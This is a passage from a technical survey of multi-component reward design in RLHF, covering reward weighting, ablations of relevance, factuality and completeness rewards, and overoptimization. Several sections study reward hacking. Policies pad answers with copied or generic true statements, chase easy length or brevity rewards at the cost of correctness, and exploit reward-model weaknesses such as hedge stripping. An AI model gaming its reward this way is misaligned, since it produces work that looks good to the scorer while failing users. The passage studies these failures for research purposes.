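Separate standardization can also give minor components too much influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports four attempts with a method it calls GDPO, though it expands the acronym differently and may mean a variant. In the first, standardizing five rewards separately diluted the signal for correctness. The others crashed or learned nothing, and none of the four beat a baseline that combined the rewards into one number and gave the lesser rewards only to correct answers. At least one failure came partly from running out of memory, so these runs are weak evidence against the method itself. They do illustrate that when five rewards have equal influence, the one the developer cares about most has only a small share.

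### When changing the weight has little effect

A developer who wants one component to matter more can raise its weight, but this works poorly when another component is much easier to satisfy. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the policy earned nearly the full reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Wu and colleagues' relevance reward rose similarly early.

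Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and reduced the length weight for DeepSeek-R1-7B. The share of overlong answers hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and going from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently raise it. It clearly increased only at 0.25. The length reward was easy enough to earn that the policy still pursued it when it counted for less.

Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%. Once the reward was conditional, lowering its weight steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

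The same idea could apply to error types. Under Wu and colleagues' rewards, "Its frame is steel" earns +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, so the relevance reward offsets more than half the penalty for being false. If a sentence had to pass the factuality model to earn the relevance reward, this one would earn nothing for relevance. But a true sentence that the factuality model wrongly flagged would then lose both rewards.

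Weights can also change during training, as in Safe RLHF, which Liu and colleagues describe as dynamically adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Weighting by reliability

A component may deserve a lower weight because its scores are unreliable, even if the error it detects is serious. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, looked for a sign of unreliability that doesn't require more human labels. They selected ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping, and had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the answers in about 70,000 human preference pairs against each rule. For each rule they measured how often the answer people preferred got the higher rating, and the entropy of the ratings:

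H = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers with rating z. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if all the ratings are equally common.

Rules with higher entropy predicted people's preferences less well. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on the two combined, although each figure rests on only ten rules. The researchers suggest that a rule with widely scattered ratings is close to guessing. They therefore set the weight of rule k to

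wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/τ)

with τ = 2. A rule with an entropy of 1 then gets about 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 2. A larger τ makes the weights more equal.

On the safety tasks in RewardBench, a test of how well reward models choose between two answers, this rule reached 88.5% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights from a small trained network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different underlying model, the rule scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%.

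The theoretical argument for the weighting formula is weaker than the correlations. Li and colleagues prove that a rule which doesn't rate better answers above worse ones gets almost no weight when a developer learns the weights from preferences. They treat such a rule as one with maximum entropy, but a rule that gave 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one would have the highest entropy possible for two ratings and would be perfect. The formula would also give the largest weight to a rule that rated every answer the same, because its entropy would be zero, even though its ratings would carry no information.

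The formula would make only a small difference for Wu and colleagues' two classifiers. The relevance model passes about half of the medium policy's sub-sentences, which is close to maximum entropy, and the factuality model passes 81.6% of its sentences. With natural logarithms, relevance would get about 10% less weight than factuality. This is consistent with the factuality model's higher accuracy on human labels, but the published weights already differ by much more than that.

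Li and colleagues tested only how accurately the combined reward chose between existing answers, and did not train a policy on it. Training could make entropy a misleading basis for the weights. If a policy learned to exploit a component until every answer passed, that component's entropy would fall to zero, and recalculating the weights would give it more influence.

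## What each component adds and prevents

Wu and colleagues first compared their full set of three reward components with a single preference reward. Then, to find out what each component contributes, they trained one policy with it and another without it.

### Three error rewards against one preference reward

The comparison covered four versions of T5-large. The starting policy was trained on human-written answers to 1,000 questions. The component policy and the preference policy both continued from the starting policy with PPO. The component policy used the three error rewards, and the preference policy used the preference reward model's score. The fourth version was trained without reinforcement learning on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions.

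The researchers had the same group of workers mark the errors in each policy's answers to 200 randomly chosen test questions. The component policy made the fewest factual errors of the four. The preference policy also made far fewer factual errors than the starting policy, but more relevance errors. The component policy made fewer relevance errors than either of them, although Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as little or none.

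The workers also compared the component policy's answers with the other policies' answers:

| Component policy compared with | Judged on | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Completeness | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| Policy trained on all human-written answers | Completeness | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference policy | Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Preference policy | Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

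The paper reports no significance tests for these figures, but it is easy to add a sign test, which drops the ties and gives the probability (p) that a fair coin would split the remaining cases at least as unevenly. On completeness, the component policy beat the preference policy on 39 questions and lost on 19 (p ≈ 0.01). On overall quality, it won 61 and lost 49 (p ≈ 0.29), so two equally good policies would often differ by that much. The 95% confidence interval for this six-point margin is roughly −4 to +16 points. The component policy's 44-to-34 lead in completeness over the policy trained on all the human-written answers is about as uncertain.

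The overall judgement is especially important because the other human measures are suited to the component policy, with workers marking errors under the same definitions that had produced the labels for its rewards. The preference reward model was trained to predict overall quality, so matching or beating the policy trained with that model on this measure counts in the component policy's favour. But the evaluation doesn't establish that people prefer the component policy's answers.

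The automatic scores on the full test set point the same way as the error counts:

| Policy | Sub-sentences passed for relevance | Sentences passed for factuality | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| All human-written answers | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference policy | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Component policy | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

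The first three scores come from the reward models that the component policy was trained against, so they are proxy rewards for that policy. The other policies had no opportunity to exploit those models. The component and preference policies differ by only 0.09 on ROUGE, which doesn't use the reward models.

Even taken at face value, the scores suggest that the preference reward achieved much of the component policy's improvement. It produced about half of the gain in factuality and four fifths of the gain in completeness, but relevance fell by three points. The relevance component didn't raise relevance above the starting policy's score, but it seems to have prevented the decline that came with the other gains.

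One published example, a question about who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, fits this pattern. The starting policy listed a single term for Arthur Meighen, from 1920 to 1926. The preference policy and the component policy both gave the correct dates of his two separate terms, but the preference policy added a sentence about when he led the Conservative Party, which the question didn't call for.

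The completeness reward can also favour background that many users wouldn't miss. ChatGPT answered a question about when the Rams went to St Louis with one sentence saying that the team moved in 1995. The component policy wrote five sentences on the history of the franchise and mentioned the move in the fourth. Wu and colleagues consider ChatGPT's answers mostly concise and factual but short of background that ambiguous questions need. They are right by the standard of this dataset, because its human-written answers include such background, but a user who only wanted the year might disagree.

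### Taking one reward away

The removal experiment trained three more policies, each without one of the components. These scores are from the development set, and the lengths are probably in tokens:

| Rewards used in training | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
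| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

One example of how the answers changed is a question about the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012. The passages don't give that figure separately, only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion including compensation, refloating, towing and scrapping. The policy trained with all three rewards described the ship and the accident, then copied the sentence about the total cost.

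Without the relevance reward, the policy's answers grew from 102 to 179 tokens on average, close to the limit of 200, and contained a lot of text copied from the passages. One answer recounted an accident, the salvage and the towing, then stated the total cost twice. The relevance model flagged three quarters of the sub-sentences. The completeness score almost tripled, but ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written answers, fell well below the starting policy's level.

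Factuality also fell, from 82.5% to 77.1%, even though the policy still had a factuality reward. This can happen because the reward is summed over sentences. If sentences average 25 tokens, the longer answers contain about seven sentences instead of four, and their total factuality reward rises from about 1.3 to 1.9. The higher completeness score adds only 0.14. On this estimate, the policy increased its reward mostly by writing more sentences, even though a larger share of them were false.

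Copying may also make an answer less useful to its reader. Pham and colleagues cite a study of AI search engines in which more precise citations went with more copying and lower perceived usefulness. Checklist rewards can cause a similar problem. When Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewarded coverage alone in *Eat Your Precision*, the answers became longer and lost to the original model's answers until the researchers added a reward for precision.

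The policy trained without the factuality reward answered the question directly but falsely, saying that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion. Across the development set, its answers were the shortest and most relevant, but it stopped drawing on the passages and made up more of what it wrote. Only 64.0% of its sentences were rated factual, a lower share than for the starting policy.

Part of that drop comes from the policy leaving out copied background, which is usually accurate. If sentences are about equally long, its answers contained roughly 28 tokens of false text each, compared with 26 for the starting policy and 18 for the policy trained with all three rewards. The factuality reward therefore appears to have removed some false text as well as adding accurate background.

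Without the completeness reward, the policy's answers were concise and mostly factual but lacked some relevant information. In one example, the policy gave a ship's class, its delivery date, and the total cost of the disaster, but left out the accident itself. The delivery date was also wrong, because in the passages it belongs to a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*.

Removing the completeness reward had the smallest effect of the three removals. Completeness fell from 0.266 to 0.123, still above the starting policy's score, although Wu and colleagues write that each score drops dramatically when the policy trains without the corresponding reward. Removing the factuality reward lowered completeness much further, to −0.177, probably because copying from the passages increases both rewards.

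The components' effects therefore overlap more than their labels suggest. The most helpful thing a policy could have written about the *Costa Concordia* is that the passages don't give a separate cost for raising the ship, but none of the components specifically rewards this.

Weakening a component is a milder test than removing it. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) trained T5 policies of three sizes on QA-FEEDBACK, using reward models stopped at different stages of training. Their accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. The more accurate reward models did not always produce better policies. However, the paper scored the policies with another set of reward models, whose accuracy figures match those Wu and colleagues published for their own. These scores are a proxy for human judgment, and people might have ranked the policies differently.

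### Checking claims without a source text

In QA-FEEDBACK, the policy can copy from the supplied passages, and the reward judges its answer against the same passages. When users ask a chatbot a question without supplying any text, the policy has to answer from what it learned in training, and the reward needs another source of evidence. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a study from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model for such questions. They started with a reward for true claims and added others, whereas the removal experiment took rewards away.

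They checked claims with VeriScore, an existing method for measuring the factuality of long answers. A language model first breaks the answer into separate claims that evidence could confirm. A program searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. T is the number of claims, and F is the number of supported claims. For the Eiffel Tower answer from earlier, T would be 2, for the date and the metal, and F would be 1, because only the date would have support.

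The original program took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the steps in parallel, with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct extracting and checking the claims, and cut the time to under five seconds. The checking alone used 32 H100 GPUs.

The reward for a correctly formatted answer is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are true, and the 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero. The second rewards detail. For the third, the original model writes its own answer to the question and judges whether that answer or the policy's is better. J is 1 if it chooses the policy's answer and 0 otherwise. This term compares general quality, so it is closer to a holistic reward than to a detector of irrelevant text, although the researchers call it a relevance reward. An answer in the wrong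 format gets −1.

An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, gets 0.73 from the first term. The other terms are small at the weights the researchers used. With λ = 0.01, doubling the number of supported claims adds about 0.007, the same as raising precision by about 0.7 percentage points. With λ = 0.1, it adds 0.07. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds 0.1, the same as raising precision by about ten points.

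The policy receives the total reward once, for the whole answer, and trains with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The design therefore separates the reward by error type without making it denser, the opposite of what the toxicity experiment did.

The researchers added the third term after seeing an answer in early experiments. When they asked the model who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered information on immigration law instead. It then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law, so the answer was accurate and detailed but told the user almost nothing about Wildes.

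An all-or-nothing reward would avoid one of these incentives. The baselines in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) include Chen and colleagues' reward and an all-or-nothing reward, which an answer earns only if the checker finds no factual inconsistency in it. Adding true facts about immigration law gains nothing under the second reward, because each new claim only adds a chance of error. But the safest answer is then a very short one, as it was when the worst step determined the reward for a mathematical solution.

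### Adding rewards one at a time

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions that a larger model had generated. It first learned from its own most accurate answers to 3,000 questions and then trained with reinforcement learning on 4,000 more. The table averages the results on six sets of questions that call for long factual answers:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Wins against the original model |
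|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

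GPT-4o decided the wins by comparing each policy's answers with the original model's. Precision and the claim counts come from the original version of VeriScore, which uses different language models from the training version but follows the same procedure. A policy that learned to exploit that procedure, for instance by making safe general claims, would therefore do well on both versions. This makes the win rate the more independent measure, but no human evaluation checked it.

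Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. Chen and colleagues warn that a reward for precision tends to make answers shorter and less detailed, but here the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. They attribute the lower win rate to the answers' facts being less relevant. General facts are easier to get right than specific ones, so a policy can raise both precision and detail by adding general facts.

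The detail reward made this worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose again, giving the best combination of these factuality scores in the table, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. On closer reading, the researchers found that the policy had included more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

Replacing the detail reward with the relevance reward raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with the model trained on the precision reward alone, the resulting model had 1.6 points lower precision and one fewer supported claim per answer. The paper's headline results, a gain of 23.1 points in precision and 23% more supported claims, come from this model. This main model uses only the precision and relevance rewards, although the paper presents the reward as having three parts.

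With all three rewards and a low weight on detail, answers had 13% more supported claims than the main model's and still won slightly more than half of the comparisons. Raising the detail weight to 0.1 gave 88% more supported claims than the original model, but a win rate of only 45.7%. The reward formula helps explain the lower win rate. Increasing the number of supported claims from 17.5, the policy's average before reinforcement learning, to 44.2 adds about 0.09 to the reward, which nearly makes up for losing the comparison.

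The heavier weight also shows a weakness of precision as a measure. The last two policies in the table have almost the same precision, but the one that gives more detail makes 17.0 unsupported claims per answer, about a third more than the other's 12.8.

Some general filler remains even in the main model's answers. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented many details, including that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The main model left such details out. It correctly said that the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736, but it also said that the hospital offers many specialties and, like many others, had a role in the response to COVID-19. The last two statements are hard to get wrong, and they would be true of most large hospitals.

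The main model's win rate also varied with the kind of question. It was 65.2% on LongFact, which asks for several paragraphs about a topic. On the hard questions in Factory, it was 47.1%, even though precision had risen most there, from 22.2% to 54.8%.

An attempt to reproduce the method got much weaker results. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) trained with the same kind of reward for 400 steps on a reduced budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on another set of questions, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and the number of supported claims fell. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the answers were almost five times as long as the original model's.

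The reproduction also included a run without the relevance reward, and its scores on long answers were within two points of those from the run with the full reward. This is only weak evidence about whether the relevance reward is needed. The relevance reward is meant to stop the policy from raising its other scores by adding irrelevant facts, but the policy hardly improved those scores in this run, so there was little of this behavior to prevent.

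### When the policy says too little

A factuality reward can also fail by making the policy withhold things it knows. In the Baidu study *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed their reward mainly to prevent this. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, split the answers into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist of facts that the model could already express. They used both the supported and refuted claims to train a truthfulness reward model, which scores a claim without searching for evidence.

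During training, the policy gets a recall reward for the share of the checklist that its answer covers correctly. A precision reward measures how many of the checklist facts the answer mentions are right. The truthfulness reward is the average score of all the claims in the answer, including those that aren't on the checklist. The weights on these three rewards add up to 1. The policy also gets small rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for excessive length. Scoring an answer requires no lookups, so it takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore when both run in parallel.

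The researchers varied the weights while training Qwen2.5-14B. Recall in this table compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32, and wins are against the original model:

| Weights for recall, precision and truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact wins | Factory wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
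| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, precision was highest, but recall fell by almost half and the policy lost most comparisons. This is expected from a reward that averages over claims. The small reward for general quality did not prevent the loss. The win rates above 90% are less impressive than they look because the opponent was not trained to answer questions and had only ten examples in its prompt to work from.

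In Li and colleagues' table, adding truthfulness raised precision considerably and left recall about the same, as long as the recall reward was present. Recall collapsed only when the recall reward was removed. These results look more favourable than the steady trade-off they describe, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall. However, the win rate on Factory fell steadily from 81.5% to 65.5%, so the extra precision came with a drawback that recall didn't capture.

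Another pair of runs seems to contradict the Meta experiment, in which adding a reward for detail lowered the win rate. The Baidu researchers started from a model that had already learned to answer questions and used FActScore, a claim checker similar to VeriScore, as the factuality reward. The model trained with that reward alone won 29.6% of comparisons with the starting model on LongFact, while the one trained with an added reward for the number of claims won 70.3%.

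The two teams used different models and reward functions, so there may be several reasons for this. One possible reason is that the policies behaved differently before the reward for detail was added. At Meta, the precision reward had already increased the number of supported claims, and extra detail brought in facts that were less relevant. At Baidu, the FActScore reward had left recall almost unchanged on LongFact and lowered it on LongWiki, so the policy probably still had relevant facts to add. If so, a developer can't tell from a component's definition alone whether it will help, and has to know which fault the policy has at the time.

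### Adding a component only to good answers

Wu and colleagues dropped the holistic score, while the Meta reward kept something like it as a safeguard. An earlier method, *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used a holistic score to decide whether a component counted at all. It used the questions, starting policy and component reward models from QA-FEEDBACK, and the holistic score came from a separate preference reward model, UltraRM-13B.

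If an answer's standardized holistic score is below 0.6, as it was for about 70% of the starting policy's sampled answers, that score is the whole reward. The factuality reward is added only above this threshold, so a true but useless answer earns nothing extra for being true. The holistic score is meant to guide the policy towards generally good answers, and the factuality reward is meant to help distinguish among them.

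To keep answers above the threshold ahead of those below it, the researchers passed the factuality reward through the logistic function, which makes it positive. If they did this for each sentence, a sentence that the model accepts earns 0.73 and one that it flags as false earns 0.27. Every additional sentence in a good answer would then increase the reward, even a false one. The holistic score may have limited the effect, since the answers did not become longer than those from an ordinary weighted sum:

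| Reward | Holistic score | Factuality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic only | 0.608 | 73.6% | 87.8 |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 75.2% | 116.8 |
| Weighted sum of both | 0.598 | 73.8% | 98.5 |
| Factuality above the threshold | 0.617 | 75.2% | 97.6 |

The threshold method matched or beat every other reward on both scores, whereas the weighted sum lowered the holistic score with almost no gain in factuality. But these are again the scores that the policies were trained to raise, and the differences are small. Wu and colleagues reported 74.9% factuality for the starting policy on the same test set. The two papers may average factuality differently, but none of these policies seems to have become much more factual than the starting policy. The table also includes only one weighted sum, and the results for short, medium and long answers showed how much the choice of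 weight matters.

GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as an outside judge, compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers counted only consistent verdicts. The threshold method won 59.1% of comparisons with the holistic reward, with a spread of 1.9 points across three training runs. It won 54.0% against the weighted sum, but with a spread of 5.9 points, so that advantage could easily be chance. It showed no advantage over the factuality reward alone, winning 49.2% of comparisons.

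Lai and colleagues added factuality because it disagreed with the holistic score least often. When they replaced it with relevance, which had agreed less well with the holistic score, the judge rated the result about as highly, with an average win rate of 55.4% compared with 54.7% for factuality. Replacing it with completeness gave only 45.0%. Agreement with the holistic score is a doubtful basis for choosing a component, because one that always agreed with the score could not correct it.

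## Whether narrow reward models are harder to overoptimize

A policy overoptimizes a reward model when its score keeps rising but its answers stop improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this for holistic rewards by tracking when the gold reward peaked and how quickly it then fell. By that standard, narrow rewards are harder to overoptimize if the gold reward peaks after more optimization or falls more slowly as optimization continues. Removing a component shows what it contributes, but doesn't measure how far a policy can optimize it before answers stop improving.

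### The case for narrow rewards

Annotators for both QA-FEEDBACK and Sparrow agreed more often about specific faults than about overall quality, so a proxy trained on fault labels is less noisy. But noise alone doesn't make the gold reward fall, so cleaner labels don't necessarily delay its peak.

A narrow question also gives a reward model fewer shortcuts to learn. People may prefer answers that are long, confident or neatly formatted, and a preference reward model can learn to reward all three. Formatting has much less to do with whether a sentence contradicts a passage. However, a reward model trained on narrow labels can still respond to other features of the text. Wu and colleagues' factuality model often misjudged sentences that condensed or reworded the passages, which creates an incentive for the policy to copy them.

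Separate scores make faults easier to trace, because a developer can see which component rose as the answers got worse. A holistic score can hide specific weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight holistic reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the reward model. The good answer scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, depending on the model, but every model did poorly on at least one kind of attack. On an attack called hedge stripping, one model scored the good answer higher only 21.4% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack. In principle, a developer could add a component aimed at a specific weakness, such as hedge stripping.

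### The case against

Each added reward model introduces its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' relevance model, for example, misclassified about three in ten sub-sentences. A policy can overoptimize by exploiting a single mistake in one model, because any gain in that model's reward raises the total.

Training can degrade qualities that no component reward measures. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image-generation model on GenEval, an automatic check of whether an image matches its prompt. The images contained the requested objects, but their compositions became simpler and backgrounds went missing. A KL penalty mostly delayed this. Adding a reward for human preferences brought back richer scenes, so in this case a holistic score protected qualities that the narrow one did not measure.

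Even flawless components can add up to a bad reward if one is easier to earn than another. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a policy that chooses between two main actions. The easy action always earns an easy reward, such as one for brevity, and earns a hard reward, such as one for correctness, with probability η. The hard action earns both with probability η. When it doesn't earn both, it still earns the hard reward with probability ρ. If each reward is worth 1, the easy action's expected total is higher by

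(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the hard action is correct 91% of the time and the easy action 10% of the time. Yet the easy action has the higher expected total, 1.10 against 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that an idealized version of GRPO, which uses exact averages instead of samples, always ends up choosing the easy action, even if the policy starts out favouring the hard one.

The proof covers only rules that treat the rewards equally. In this model, giving the hard reward a weight above 1/ρ reverses the result. This threshold is 1.11 when ρ is 0.9 and 5 when ρ is 0.2, so a weight that works on easy questions can fail on hard ones. In experiments with language models, Li and colleagues found that lowering the weight of the easier reward delayed the collapse without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

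Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, one policy trained on correctness plus brevity answered "1" with no working. The right answer is 4. Qwen3-4B trained on the sum of the two rewards solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts. When it could earn the brevity reward only with a correct answer, it solved 58.1%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in mathematics, where the total reward rose as accuracy fell because the policy had earned nearly all the available reward for format and length.

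### A preference score built from 13 questions

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, tested directly whether a score built from narrower questions is harder to overoptimize. They had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, including factuality, relevance, readability, repetition, bias and whether it had enough detail. They added the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, standardized all the scores, and used logistic regression to predict which of two answers people preferred:

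P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ( Σ_c λ_c · (r_c(A) − r_c(B)) )

Here r_c is the score for feature c and λ_c is its fitted coefficient. The compositional model predicts a holistic preference from the 14 feature scores alone.

They built one version with GPT-3.5 as the rater and another with Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter Google model. For comparison, they trained a standard preference reward model by fine-tuning Flan-T5-XL on the same preferences. They took 20,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, which contains conversations with an AI assistant, and SHP, which contains replies to Reddit posts.

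Go and colleagues tested overoptimization using two existing preference reward models, which other developers had trained on larger datasets, as gold models. They relabelled the preferences with the gold models and fitted each type of proxy to the new labels. A smaller Flan-T5 model then wrote 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, and the proxy picked the best of n. The gap between proxy and gold scores grew with n for every proxy, but it was smaller for the compositional models and appeared at a larger n.

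The table gives the rank correlation between the average proxy and gold scores as n increased. It also gives results from a separate test, in which proxies fitted to the original human preferences picked the best of 16 answers. Claude 2 compared each pick with a random answer from the same 16.

| Proxy | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
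| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.926 | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Standard preference model | 0.665 | 0.057 | 0.588 | 0.564 |

The average proxy score always rises with n, because a larger n gives the proxy more answers to choose from. The rank correlation therefore measures how consistently the gold score rose too, and it can be near 1 even if the gold score rose only slightly. The test of the GPT-3.5 version was also easier, because the cost of running it limited n to 16. By the usual formula for best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, that moves the answers 1.8 units of KL divergence from the starting model, compared with 4.5 at n = 256.

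The fairest comparison is between the two proxies that use Flan-T5-XL. On HH-RLHF, their win rates differ by 0.154, more than three times the standard error of the difference. On SHP, their win rates differ by only 0.016, which could easily be due to chance, although the rank correlations differ greatly.

Go and colleagues also trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data. They used one model in each pair to select answers and checked how much lower the other model scored them. Paired compositional models agreed much more closely than paired standard ones, and needed only about 500 examples to do so. This shows that compositional models depend less on which preferences are in the training data. The test can't detect mistakes in the ratings, because both models in a pair used the same rater.

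The separate scores did make the optimization easier to follow. As n grew, the selected answers gained more in detail and attention to context than in readability. Some coefficients also had unexpected signs. In the Flan-T5-XL version, readability had a coefficient of −0.120 and relevance −0.056, so a more relevant answer would score slightly lower if nothing else changed. Because the features overlap, these signs don't mean that people dislike relevance, but training a policy on the score would still penalize relevance in this way.

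### What else could explain the result

The two kinds of proxy differ in how many parameters they fit, as well as in narrowness. Logistic regression fits about 14 coefficients, while fine-tuning adjusts a network of 3 billion parameters. A model with so few coefficients can learn few accidental patterns from 20,000 preferences, whatever its features are.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose features, then built compositional models with 5, 14 or 50 of them. On SHP, the 5-feature version gave the most consistent scores when trained on different halves of the data, even though it predicted people's choices least accurately (61.9%, compared with 67.9% for 50 features). The answers it selected beat random answers in 65.1% of comparisons, compared with 55% for the 50-feature version. They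 suspect that the larger models fitted noise. However, the 14-feature version had the highest win rate, 68.5%, so using fewer features doesn't always help.

One of the 13 features, helpfulness, was also broad, and rating it is close to giving a holistic score. When Go and colleagues used only the Flan-T5-XL rating for helpfulness, the win rate on HH-RLHF was 0.707, so this one feature accounts for about three quarters of the gain over the standard model. The first six features reached 0.754 and all 14 reached 0.742, but with standard errors of about 0.03, neither is clearly better than helpfulness alone.

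This suggests that much of the improvement came from prompting a language model instead of fine-tuning it on a small dataset. Go and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the standard model may not have had enough preferences to learn from. One of their gold models, a holistic model with more training data, scored 0.829 on HH-RLHF, slightly more than any compositional model. They didn't run the gold-model test with helpfulness alone, so it is unclear whether one broad prompted question would have been just as hard to overoptimize.

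The experiment's differences from fine-grained RLHF also limit what it can show. Every feature scored the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't test dense rewards. It also used best-of-n sampling, which can choose only among answers that the starting model already writes. Under reinforcement learning, a policy can develop behaviour that was very rare at the start, such as the solutions with more than 140 steps that some process reward models encouraged.

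### Attribute scores under reinforcement learning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attribute scores with PPO as well as best-of-n in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their reward model learned to predict human ratings of several attributes, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. They expected it to be harder to exploit because a policy would have to do well on every attribute. But if the scores are summed or averaged, a large gain on one attribute can outweigh a loss on another.

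They built all the reward models on Gemma-2B, trained a policy of the same size, and used a 7-billion-parameter preference reward model as gold. The prompts came from a different source than the proxies' training data, which makes exploitation more likely. They compared:

- a plain preference reward model;
- ODIN, which separates quality from length;
- GRM, which adds training on text generation to preference training;
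- the average of a preference model and a separately trained attribute model;
- a joint model, in which one network learns preferences and attributes together.

ODIN's gold score fell during PPO, and GRM's fell as best-of-n selection became stronger. The separately trained pair did better than both, and its gold score rose steadily in both tests. But in best-of-n it did worse than the plain preference model. Zhang and colleagues blame the weaker attribute model, which had much less training data because detailed ratings are harder to collect than preferences.

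The joint model did best. Its training loss is the usual preference loss plus the squared error on the attribute ratings, so both tasks shape the same internal representation. The policy did about as well when it received only the joint model's preference score as when it received the average of its preference and attribute scores. The attribute labels therefore seem to have helped by improving the holistic reward, and the policy didn't need separate rewards for the attributes.

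Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. If preferences and attribute ratings tend to agree, then under some further assumptions

average attribute score ≥ c · preference score − ε

for constants c and ε, so a high preference score guarantees a certain average attribute score. But the guarantee covers only the average, which can hide a low score for correctness, and it concerns the model's predicted scores. If the shared representation has a flaw that a policy can exploit, both scores can rise while the answers get worse.

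### When a more accurate component trains a worse policy

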